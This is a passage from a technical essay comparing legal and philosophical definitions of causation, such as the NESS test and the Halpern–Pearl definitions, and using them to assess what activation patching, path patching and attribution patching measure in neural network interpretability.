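C is a switch that gives E the value of B when C is on and the value of A when C is off. Suppose A, B and C are all on. C and B together are sufficient for E whatever the value of A, but B alone is not, so C is weakly necessary and is a NESS cause. C is not a but-for cause, because if it were off, E would take its value from A and stay on. That alternative route is irrelevant under the NESS test because E did not come about that way.

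Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proved that every but-for cause is also a NESS cause, so replacing the but-for test with the NESS test can add causes but never remove any.

In this example, the definition gives one cause too many. A and B are together sufficient for E, because both signals are on and C has to pass one of them. B alone is not sufficient. A therefore meets the definition of a cause of E, even though C was blocking A's signal.

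No single law leads from A and B to E. Their sufficiency follows from two laws taken together, "if C and B, then E" and "if not C and A, then E". Wright's notion of causal sufficiency excludes this kind of inference, but Beckers's version allows it when one equation combines several laws. A finer model removes the error. Let G = C and B, H = A and not C, and E = G or H. H is then off, so A has no active route to E and is no longer a cause, while B and C still are.

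### What counts as sufficient

Before Beckers's paper, Halpern argued that the NESS test lacked a definition of sufficiency. He used Wright's version of the poisoned tea and the shooting. The poisoning of Victoria's tea and her drinking it together look sufficient for her death, but the drinking alone is not, so the poisoning seems to be a cause.

Wright answered that the set also needs Victoria to be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replied that this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because Victoria ends up dead whether the poison kills her or she has already died. He also asked where the list of extra conditions would end. It might have to include that Victoria was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

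The distinction between lawful and causal sufficiency answers the first point, but it relies on the idea of a causal law. In his later paper, Halpern objects that Wright neither defines a causal law nor explains when one is "relevant". Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the structural-equation approach, had made a related complaint. He shared the intuition behind the NESS test but thought the language of logical necessity and sufficiency could not express it.

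Beckers replies that structural equations are the causal laws Wright needs. Pearl describes an equation as a law that gives a variable's value for every combination of inputs. Wright describes a causal law as running only from its conditions to their consequence, and an equation has the same direction. Wright is sceptical of structural equations, but Beckers suspects that he really objects to the counterfactual definitions of causation that people have built on them.

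Using equations also limits which conditions can be listed, because only variables in the model can belong to a sufficient set. Victoria's lack of immunity is either a variable or part of the background. The drawback is that every verdict is relative to a model, though Halpern considers this an advantage because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the world better.

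In the effluent example, the verdict on the second defendant can depend on that choice. Halpern thinks it should depend on whether the first defendant could have released an intermediate amount or only all or nothing. Under Beckers's definition, adding intermediate amounts to the model makes no difference, because a witness has to use the actual value, 15 units, which is already sufficient. To reach Wright's verdict, a modeller has to represent the first discharge as 15 separate units, so that one of them can serve as the witness for the second defendant's 13 units.

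### The charge of circularity

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argued that Wright faced a dilemma. In their example, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port on time. A second bridge has also collapsed farther up the river. Wright held that only the first collapse caused the delay, because the ship never reached the second bridge.

Fumerton and Kress replied that the second collapse also belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the delay: the ship was below the second bridge, the bridge was blocking the channel, and there was no other route. If "sufficient" means lawfully sufficient, the second collapse passes the NESS test. A falling barometer could likewise pass as a cause of the storm that follows it. Wright can exclude these cases by requiring causal sufficiency, but then he is using causation to define causation.

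Structural equations give the right verdict on the bridges because the case has the same structure as BACKUP. The first collapse is P, the second collapse is S, and K is the second bridge stopping the ship. K never happens, so S is not a cause. Fumerton and Kress rely on a law that no ship below a blocked bridge can get past it. Reasoning directly from that law to the delay is like leaving K out of the model.

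But this does not answer the charge of circularity, because whoever wrote the equations already knew what affects what. Halpern argues that the definition is not circular, because the equations describe what would happen under interventions and the definition uses them to work out which events caused which. This is a good reply for someone who knows how a mechanism works and wants to know what caused a particular result. It will not satisfy a philosopher who wants to explain causation without assuming any causal knowledge, which is what Fumerton and Kress understood Wright to be attempting. Even they allowed that an account based on causal sufficiency could be valuable. Interpretability researchers need only the more modest kind of account, which assumes causal knowledge, because they have the network's equations.

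Fumerton and Kress also objected that the test presupposes a deterministic world. Suppose someone plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays. No set of earlier conditions guarantees the explosion, so planting the bomb is not a NESS cause of the damage, although it is plainly a cause. This objection matters little for a forward pass, because the input and the weights determine the output.

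Fumerton and Kress were less troubled by the number of NESS causes. If a railway switchman fails to prevent a collision, the set of conditions that guarantees the collision also includes the fact that Bill Gates was not watching over him. They thought it unrealistic to expect a factual test to narrow the list much. Courts do most of the narrowing later, when they decide who was responsible.

### Irrelevant members of sufficient sets

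A careless statement of the test would make anything a cause. If a set of conditions, N, is sufficient for a basement fire, then N plus the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt is also sufficient, and the shirt is trivially necessary for that larger set to exist. The NESS test requires that the set stop being sufficient when the candidate is removed. The shirt fails this requirement because N is sufficient without it.

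Fumerton and Kress found a way around that requirement, using the fact that either the owner is not wearing a blue shirt or N holds. This fact alone does not guarantee a fire, because it would also be true if the owner were wearing white and N did not hold. But if the owner is wearing a blue shirt, N must hold and the fire follows, so the shirt counts as a necessary element of a sufficient set. They repair the test by excluding any set whose other members contain something that is already sufficient, even as one half of an "either–or" statement.

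Beckers's definition does not need this extra rule, because his sets contain only variables with particular values and no compound statements. Adding a variable for the "either–or" statement would not bring the problem back, because a set has to remain sufficient under every setting of the other variables. If the new variable and the shirt are both held at 1 while N is set to 0, the fire does not occur, because it depends on N.

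### Three formalizations that Beckers rejects

Beckers knew of three earlier attempts to formalize the NESS test and thought all of them wrong. He judged them mainly by two requirements he found in Wright's account: every but-for cause must count as a cause, and if A causes B and B causes C, then A must count as a cause of C.

Richard Baldwin and Eric Neufeld's 2004 version is flawed in a different way, because its verdicts depend on how an equation is written. Suppose the equation is "E = A and B", and both A and B are off. Either one being off is enough to keep E off, so both are NESS causes of E = 0. Baldwin and Neufeld's definition counts neither as a cause, but it counts both if the equation is rewritten in the equivalent form "not E = not A or not B". Beckers also objects that the definition relies on but-for dependence under hypothetical interventions, as the Halpern–Pearl definitions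 do, and Wright rejects that approach.

Halpern proposed his own version in the paper that criticised Wright. He calls a set of events strongly sufficient if it guarantees the effect in every context, both alone and together with any other events that actually happened. An event is a cause if removing it from some strongly sufficient set leaves a set that is not strongly sufficient. This definition works for the poisoned tea if the model includes a variable for whether Victoria was still alive when the poison took effect.

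Halpern's test fails in a story about a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee does not. If the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots, her shot is a but-for cause of the death. But in this model the victim dies in every context, so the empty set is already strongly sufficient, and removing the supervisor's shot from a set makes no difference. Under Halpern's test, the death therefore has no cause. Beckers avoids this result because his definition of sufficiency covers every combination of the two shots, including the one in which neither person fires. The empty set is then not sufficient, and the supervisor's shot is a cause.

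Alexander Bochman's 2018 version fails both of Beckers's requirements. Bochman says that actual causation is not transitive in his theory, and one of his examples contains a but-for cause that his definition excludes.

### The cost of chaining

A test for circuits needs chains. Without them, only variables in the output's own equation could be causes, and a component in an early layer could affect the output through later ones without ever counting. But Beckers also shows that chaining can give strange results, using these two equations:

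D = C

E = D or not C

Suppose C is on. Then C = 1 is a direct NESS cause of D = 1, and D = 1 is a direct NESS cause of E = 1, so C = 1 is a NESS cause of E = 1. If C had been off, "not C" would have turned E on. So E occurs whether C is on or off, and C's value counts as a cause of it in both cases.

A story by the philosopher Ned Hall, which Halpern retells, has this structure. Billy is in hospital with a mild illness. One dose of medicine is harmless, but two are lethal. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not, and Billy survives. The treatment on Monday (C) caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back (D), and holding back kept Billy alive (E). Chaining these two claims implies that the treatment on Monday caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. Yet if Monday's doctor had forgotten him, Tuesday's doctor would have given him a single dose, and he would still have been alive. Under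 the Halpern–Pearl definition, the treatment is not a cause of his being alive, and Halpern accepts that causation is not always transitive.

BACKUP has a similar problem when P is off. P = 0 turns K on, and K turns Y on, so P = 0 is a NESS cause of Y = 1. In the clean run, P = 1 was a NESS cause of the same output. Beckers calls the equivalent verdict about Suzy and Billy unacceptable, because it makes Suzy's failure to throw a cause of the bottle breaking. The verdict is easier to defend in BACKUP, where losing P activated the backup, but a researcher still can't learn what difference P makes from being told that it causes the output whether it is on or off. Beckers's remedy, the Counterfactual NESS definition, keeps the chains but also compares the route from C to E with the routes that would have operated if C had taken a different value.

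## Rival definitions built on counterfactuals

Beckers's comparison of routes borrows from the main rival to the NESS test, a family of definitions in which every causal claim includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known ones, which keep the but-for question but allow some other variables to be fixed first. C is a cause if the effect depends on C once those variables are suitably fixed.

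Definitions that test for dependence while holding other variables fixed must restrict how those variables can be fixed. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's reaches it first. If we remove Billy's throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's, which is the right result. But if we remove Suzy's throw, it depends on Billy's, although his rock missed. Halpern and Pearl published one set of restrictions in 2001 and a stricter set in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern proposed a simpler rule that allows a variable to be fixed only at the value it actually had.

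### The modified definition

Let X stand for one or more variables whose actual values are x. In the 2015 version, X = x is a cause of E = e if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and E = e both hold in the actual run.
- There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes E = e false.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

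If X is a single variable and W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant variables. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause contains several variables, Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

In BACKUP, P is a cause because Y turns off if P is turned off while K is held at 0, its value in the clean run. S is not a cause, because Y stays at 1 whatever S does as long as P is on. S also can't join P in a larger cause, since P is enough without it. These verdicts are correct, and a researcher can reach them by experiment, but has to pin K at its clean-run value while ablating P because an ordinary ablation of P lets K turn on.

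The same reasoning identifies Suzy's throw as the cause, provided that the model has variables for the hits as well as the throws. In such a model, Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Billy's rock did not actually hit, and when that fact is held fixed, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw. Holding actual facts fixed never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

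In OR, neither input is a cause alone. Turning A1 off doesn't change the output while A2 keeps its actual value of 1, and the same is true of A2. Turning both off does change the output, so the pair is a cause and each input is part of it. In TWO-OF-THREE, each of the three pairs is a cause. The set of all three inputs is not a cause, because turning off any two is enough to turn Y off.

Halpern concedes that the older versions may have an advantage in counting each input of an OR as a cause by itself. But the new version can distinguish an OR from a case where the effect needs both inputs, because it counts each input as a cause by itself only when both are needed.

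He also shows that the verdict depends on how finely the model describes the mechanism. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. If the model has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", holding the first two at 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning and also on the match, so each is a cause by itself. If the model's only extra variable is "match without lightning", the lightning is the sole cause and the match is not even part of a cause.

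That last model has the same equations as BACKUP. Halpern considers this flexibility an advantage, because someone who adds a variable for the mechanism presumably cares how the fire came about. A circuit leaves less room for choice, because K either is a component or isn't, and adding it to a circuit that works like OR would misdescribe the circuit.

### What the earlier versions allowed

The original definition lets W take any values, including ones it did not actually have. In OR, a researcher can therefore set A2 to 0 and find that Y depends on A1, which makes A1 a cause by itself.

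The original definition adds a sufficiency condition to exclude Billy's throw. The effect must still occur when X has its actual value and W has its new values, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock misses, as it actually did.

In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this condition does not handle. In their example, a prisoner dies if either B fires a gun that A has loaded or C fires a gun that he has loaded himself. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause, because the death would depend on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 update requires the effect to still occur when only some of the changes to W are made. This excludes A's loading, because the prisoner lives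 if C does not shoot and B still holds his fire. The modified definition excludes it more directly, because it does not allow the supposition that B shot.

Some odd results remained after the update. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, neither older version counts B's voters as causes of A's victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, both versions count them as causes. This is because, if eight of A's voters had chosen the third candidate, one of B's voters could have forced a tie by also switching to that candidate. The modified definition does not allow the supposition about A's voters. Halpern proves that anything it counts as part of a cause is also a cause under both older versions.

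The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had also proposed holding variables at their actual values, but he tested one path at a time and froze every variable off that path. Halpern gives a case where this fails. A turns on B and C, and either of them turns on D, so A is a but-for cause of D. But the path through B makes no difference when C is frozen at 1, and the same is true of the path through C when B is frozen at 1. Any circuit method that tests paths one at a time can miss a cause in the same way.

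### Agreement and disagreement with NESS

The modified definition identifies groups whose loss destroys the effect, while the NESS test identifies groups whose presence guarantees it. The two often pick out the same components. In their paper on *Audita*, a system for tracing accidents among cooperating AI agents, Du and Chen (2026) proved that the definition and the test agree on monotone models, in which turning a variable on never turns another off. In these models, a variable is part of a cause under the modified definition exactly when it is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

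In a monotone model, holding other variables fixed never helps show that X is a cause. Turning X off can only lower the other variables, so fixing them at their actual values can only help preserve the effect. A cause is therefore a minimal blocking set, which is a group of variables whose joint ablation turns off the output, while ablating only some of them does not. To turn off the output, a group must include at least one member of every minimal sufficient set, meaning every sufficient set that contains no smaller one. In the OR case, the minimal sufficient sets are A1 alone and A2 alone, so a blocking set must include both.

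This agreement has limits. Du and Chen get monotone models partly by first removing preempted commands, which they identify by separately checking whether each command's effect reached the outcome. Their version of NESS also doesn't link causes into chains. If chaining is allowed, the two tests can disagree even on a monotone model. Let M = A or B, and let E = M and A, with A and B both on. B helps to turn on M, and M helps to turn on E, so B is a NESS cause of E by chaining. But E is on exactly when A is on, so B is not part of any cause under the modified definition.

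The tests can also disagree when components switch each other off. Beckers gives this case:

E = (C and D) or A

A = not D

Suppose C is on and D is off, so A and E are on. C is not a NESS cause of E, because A is sufficient for E without C, and C with D = 0 is not sufficient for E. C is a cause under the 2005 definition, because setting D to 1 turns A off and leaves E depending on C, and the sufficiency condition also holds.

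Under the modified definition, C alone is not a cause, because D has to stay at 0 or follow its own equation. But C and D together are a cause, because changing both turns E off, while changing only one leaves it on. C is therefore part of a cause, although its route to E never operated.

The NESS verdict is better for attribution because C's signal did not reach E. The modified definition can give the same verdict if the model has a separate variable, G = C and D, for C's route. Holding G at its actual value of 0 makes E depend on D alone, so C no longer counts as a cause.

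Another of Beckers's examples produces the opposite error. A and C are both on, and either is enough to turn on D, which turns on F, which turns on E. An emergency route also turns E on if A and D are both off. A and C are both NESS causes of E. But ablating one leaves the other to keep E on, and ablating both triggers the emergency route, which also turns E on, so neither is even part of a cause under the modified definition. Again, adding a separate variable for the emergency route and holding it at 0 fixes the problem by making the pair a cause. Whether a network has such a variable depends on whether its routes pass through separate components before they meet.

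### Counterfactual NESS

Beckers and Joost Vennekens first combined the two approaches by adding to NESS the condition that C must have an alternative value that would not also be a NESS cause of the same effect. This definition gives the wrong answer for the trainee assassin, who shoots and kills the victim but whose supervisor would have shot if he had not. If the trainee had not shot, this would have caused the supervisor to shoot and so caused the death. Both values of the trainee's variable are therefore NESS causes, so the definition does not count his shot as a cause.

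Beckers therefore compares the paths. A path lists the variables between C and E, so a direct cause has an empty path. C = c is a Counterfactual NESS cause of E = e if it meets two conditions:

- C = c is a NESS cause of E = e along some path p.
- There is an alternative value of C that would not be a NESS cause of E = e along p, or along any path whose variables all belong to p.

The trainee's shot kills the victim directly, along the empty path. His failure to shoot would have killed the victim only through the supervisor. The paths differ, so his shot is a cause. BACKUP has the same structure, so P is also a cause.

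If the trainee loses his nerve, however, his failure to shoot is not a cause of the death. The failure leads to the death along the path through the supervisor, but shooting would have led to it along the empty path, which has no variables and so is contained in every other path. Similarly, when P is off in BACKUP, that is not a cause of the output. This removes the awkward result that P causes Y whether it is on or off.

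The definition also gives the expected verdict that Billy's hospital treatment on Monday is not a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. But if Monday's doctor had forgotten to treat him, the forgetting would count as a cause of his survival, because the equations then match those of BACKUP with P on. That verdict sounds absurd for a doctor, though it is reasonable for a circuit. Halpern had already argued from similar pairs of cases that equations alone cannot capture every causal judgement. He proposed ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring contingencies that are less normal than what happened. People have firm expectations about what doctors should do, but there is no comparable standard for a forward pass.

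### How much each cause contributed

If a vote in an 11–0 election and a vote in a 6–5 election both count as causes, none of these definitions distinguishes them. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* does so by assigning each cause a degree of responsibility. If C is a cause under the original definition, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the effect depends on C. If C is not a cause, its degree is 0. A winning voter's degree is 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where five others would have to switch first.

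In OR, A1 becomes decisive once A2 is off, so each input gets 1/2. In an OR with n inputs, an input is decisive only when the other n − 1 are off, so each gets 1/n. In TWO-OF-THREE, turning off one other input is enough, so each gets 1/2. The score reflects how close a component is to being decisive, and the scores need not add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to assess fault tolerance, since low scores mean that a system can survive several simultaneous failures.

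For BACKUP, P's score depends on whether K may be held at its actual value. If it may, P scores 1, because holding K there does not count as a change. However, Chockler and Halpern note that a similar case, in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but misses, contradicts the assumption that Billy's aim is perfect. If such contingencies are ruled out, Suzy's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, and so does P's. Both scores are useful, since 1 describes P's role when the backup stays inactive and 1/2 describes how well the circuit is protected against losing P.

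In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees start from NESS instead. They accept that an event either is a cause or is not, but events differ in how many sufficient sets they are necessary to. For each event, they count the sets of actual events that are sufficient for the effect but would not be sufficient without that event, then divide by the total of these counts for all the events.

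They count every sufficient set of this kind, not only the minimal ones, because counting only minimal sets can give too small a share to a cause that is sufficient alone. For example, suppose a committee of five passes a motion if the first member supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote in favour. The first member belongs to one minimal sufficient set and each of the others to three, so counting only minimal sets gives the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, even though only the first member could have passed the motion alone. When the larger sets count too, the first member is needed in 11 sets and each of the others in three, so the shares are 11/23 and 3/23. The result is closely related to the Banzhaf index of voting power, and Shapley values weight the same kind of count differently.

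The table applies the definitions and measures to the clean runs.

| Definition or measure | OR | TWO-OF-THREE | BACKUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | the pair | each pair | P |
| Counterfactual NESS | A1, A2 | A1, A2, A3 | P |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | P: 1, or 1/2 if K may not be pinned |
| Degree of causation | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | P: 1/2, S: 1/2 |

The degree of causation separates OR from TWO-OF-THREE, but it gives S half the credit in BACKUP. Braham and van Hees model an outcome as a function of people's actions, with no variables in between, so K does not appear and BACKUP looks like OR. To give P all the credit, a researcher would need to apply Braham and van Hees's count to P and K, the inputs in Y's own equation.

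Their measure also depends on what counts as one cause. Three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would kill the fish, so each firm gets a score of 1/3. If the first firm buys the third firm and keeps dumping both toxins, counting by firm gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although the river receives the same toxins. Braham and van Hees prefer to count by action, which gives the merged firm 2/3. A circuit researcher faces the same choice between scoring a whole layer and adding up the scores of its heads.

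Causes of unequal size are harder to handle. In Dyrkolbotn's poisoning case, Julie gave a whole lethal dose and Jane gave half of one. If Julie could have given nothing, she alone is a cause under the modified definition. If her only alternative was half a dose, she and Jane are a cause together. Giving Julie the extra option of giving nothing therefore means Jane is no longer part of a cause, although neither woman did anything different. Jane's status under the NESS test changes in the same way.

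Braham and van Hees avoid the problem by dividing quantities into equal units. If one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin, another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is lethal, they treat the total as five half-litre actions. The first firm gets 4/5 and the second gets 1/5, which are their shares of the total. This would be easy to compute for neurons that jointly push another neuron past a threshold, but only if they all push the same way. The method excludes preventive actions, such as dumping an antidote, and a neuron can have a negative effect as well as a positive one.

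## What activation patching and path patching measure

Interpretability researchers rarely state which definition of causation they use, but they choose one implicitly when they decide which run of a network to alter, which value to copy into it and which components to hold fixed. The most common choice is a version of the but-for test, so like that test it misses redundant causes.

### Noising and denoising

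In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input, saves its activations, and copies some of them into a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, replace one component's output with the saved one, and measure how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating the second run for each component gives each one a score.

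The second prompt determines which components the scores can identify. Using the Louvre prompt identifies components that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt identifies components that register the language. A component with the same activation on both prompts always scores zero, however much it contributes to the output.

Researchers call this direction noising, because it puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run. If Y measures the behaviour and M is the component, the two scores are:

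noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with M corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with M clean) − Y(corrupted run)

In both cases the network recomputes everything downstream of M.

Noising is the but-for test, with the corrupted value as the alternative to what actually happened. Denoising tests whether M's clean value is enough to restore the behaviour when the network otherwise runs on the corrupted input. This is close to section 27 of the third Restatement, under which a court removes the other sufficient acts and asks whether the remaining one made a difference. Beckers's definition of a NESS cause has a stricter standard for sufficiency, because the effect must occur under every setting of the other variables, while denoising tests only one.

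Papers use the term "activation patching" inconsistently. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), it means denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default. Its documentation describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. In the toy OR circuit, noising A1 has an effect of 0 because A2 keeps the output on, while denoising A1 has an effect of 1 because A1 can turn the output on alone. In an AND circuit, where Y is on only if A1 and A2 are both on, noising A1 has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0, since A2 is still off. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend noising to find the parts of an AND and denoising to find the parts of an OR.

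*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified network. The effect of copying a component's value from one input to another depends on how much the value differs between the inputs, while the effect of removing the component depends on how large the value was. Neither effect limits the size of the other. If many components each carry enough signal to flip the output, copying the value of any one of them flips it, even though the network would still work without that component.

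Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Noising detects the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising detects only the neuron, whose clean value contains the result of everything before it. Restoring the head alone does not recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still corrupted. A successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section of the circuit, and the researcher still has to work out what that cross-section depends on.

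### Path patching

When a researcher noises a component, every later component can react, and some reactions hide the effect. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to separate the heads that act directly on GPT-2 small's output from those that act through other heads. To measure how one head affects a receiver, which can be a later head or the final state of the residual stream, they run the model four times:

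1. They run the corrupted input and save the activations.
2. They run the clean input and save the activations.
3. They run the clean input with the head set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value, and record what the receiver would compute.
4. They run the clean input again with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it respond normally, and compare the logit difference with the original.

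Path patching is still a but-for test, but it tests one route while the others stay as they were. In BACKUP, path patching the direct route from P to Y holds K at 0, so P scores 1 instead of the 0 it gets under ordinary noising. S still scores 0. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same results because it also holds K at its actual value.

This verdict depends on freezing the right components. Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLPs respond to the change, along with the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream. If K were an MLP, it would turn on during the third run and P would score 0 again.

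Freezing also makes no difference in OR or TWO-OF-THREE, because no component reacts to a change in another. Path patching A1 gives 0 in both. A1 is still part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but a researcher who ranks components by their individual scores will discard it. Automated methods can have the same problem. For example, ACDC, as Barez and colleagues describe it, works backwards from the output, path patches each edge and drops those whose effect falls below a threshold.

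Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They rewrite the network so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For example, a network with two layers and skip connections computes

Y = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

where x appears four times, once for each route. A researcher can give some copies of x the clean input and others the corrupted one. This solves the problem Halpern found with testing one path at a time, in which A turns on B and C, and either of them turns on D. Corrupting A's two routes separately has no effect, but corrupting them together turns D off.

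Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mainly use path patching to check hypotheses. The researcher names the paths they think matter, corrupts all the others, and measures how much the output changes. A hypothesis can pass this check and still omit a cause, such as A2 in OR, just as a faithful circuit can.

### Estimating the scores with gradients

Noising every component takes a separate run for each one. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes how steeply Y changes with each activation:

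estimated change in Y = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of Y at the clean activation

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose Y = min(1, 2A), and A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Y is flat around A = 1, so the slope and the estimate are both 0, although setting A to 0 would lower Y to 0. Kramár and colleagues found such errors in attention. A head uses softmax to convert raw scores into weights on the positions in the text, and softmax flattens out when one position already has nearly all the weight. Their correction recomputes the weights exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the network.

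In OR, the estimate for A1 is also 0, because A1 + A2 = 2 and the cap is at 1. A more accurate estimate would not help, since the true noising effect is 0 too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports an OR of this kind inside attention. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If the first position's score is removed, softmax shifts its weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also changes nothing, but removing both changes the output.

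Edin and colleagues prove that the slope for a score shrinks towards zero when all the positions with substantial weight contribute much the same thing. The weights must sum to 1, which acts like the cap in OR. Kramár and colleagues' proposed correction cannot detect the first position either, because the weight that the first position loses and the weight that the second gains cancel out.

BACKUP can also produce a zero through cancellation. Suppose Y is the sum of P and K. Raising P raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through K, so P's total slope is zero. Kramár and colleagues worry about near-cancellations, where a small error in one slope can hide a real effect. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer has the same effect as holding its output at the clean value.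 When GradDrop blocks K's layer, P's slope is 1, the same direct effect that path patching isolates by freezing K.

The table shows the size of each score. In the gradient row, AND is A1 × A2 and Y in BACKUP is P + K.

| Procedure | A1 in AND | A1 in OR | A1 in TWO-OF-THREE | P in BACKUP | S in BACKUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path patching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
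| Attribution patching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NESS cause? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

No procedure matches the bottom row. Path patching never identifies a component that did nothing as a cause, but it misses both kinds of duplicative causation. Denoising correctly identifies A1 as a cause in OR, but it also identifies S as a cause, even though S's signal never reached the output.

### Mueller's case that patching misses causes

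Mueller argued in 2024 that methods based on counterfactuals systematically miss redundant causes. A layer with n neurons supplies n simultaneous inputs to whatever comes next, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of the original was redundant. Mueller concluded that ablating one component at a time probably misses more components than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many or what kinds.

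Redundant components can do different jobs. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, the first two may have almost identical effects, so ablating only one would change little. More varied prompts could show that their effects differ.

One of two objections Mueller considers is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. He replies that the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that overlooks redundant components will miss those kinds in particular. This is a strong reply, because a researcher who uses only that method would have no way to notice the gap.

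The other objection is that effects in a network come in degrees. In addition to his point about thresholds, Mueller replies that measured effects can still vanish along a chain. A neuron may strongly influence a second neuron, which strongly influences the output, but the first neuron may have little effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels the second neuron's contribution. This example shows that a continuous measure can miss a cause, but not how often that happens.

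Mueller proposes more varied data, greedy searches over groups of components, and shared toy models with built-in overdetermination and preemption for testing methods. He also recommends patching in both directions and counting a component as part of the circuit if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour.

The rule finds every input of AND and OR. It still finds none of the inputs of TWO-OF-THREE, where noising and denoising both give 0 for each input. It wrongly includes S in BACKUP.

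Mueller also asks whether a different theory of causation would do better. He considers inferential theories, such as Mackie's, on which certain causes are always followed by certain effects, but doubts that researchers could find evidence for such claims that distinguished causation from strong correlation. This would be a serious problem for a test based on observed regularities. It is less serious for Beckers's version of NESS, because a researcher can set the other variables and run the network to check whether a set is sufficient. Mueller keeps the counterfactual theory because it is so easy to intervene on networks, which also makes a NESS test easier to run.

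### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

In June 2026, a team that included Mueller showed exactly how the two directions of patching differ. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use terms from causal mediation analysis, which divides a total effect among the routes that carry it. They call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" and the noising effect the "natural indirect effect". Judea Pearl had used the second name for what they call the first, so the labels alone can mislead. The difference between the two is the interaction effect:

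noising effect = denoising effect + interaction effect

interaction effect = Y(clean run) − Y(corrupted run with M clean) − Y(clean run with M corrupted) + Y(corrupted run)

Adding the denoising effect to the second line cancels two of its terms and leaves the noising effect. The interaction effect reflects how later layers respond to a transformer component's output combined with everything that bypassed the component. The component adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum. The four runs pair a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted bypass, in every combination. If later layers responded to the two contributions separately, swapping the component's value would change Y by the same amount with either bypass, and the interaction effect would be 0.

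For A1 in OR, the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because A1 matters less when A2 is on. In AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because A1 matters only when A2 is on. In TWO-OF-THREE it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, although A1's effect depends on the other inputs. A1 makes a difference when exactly one of A2 and A3 is on, but the experiments cover only the cases where A2 and A3 are both on or both off.

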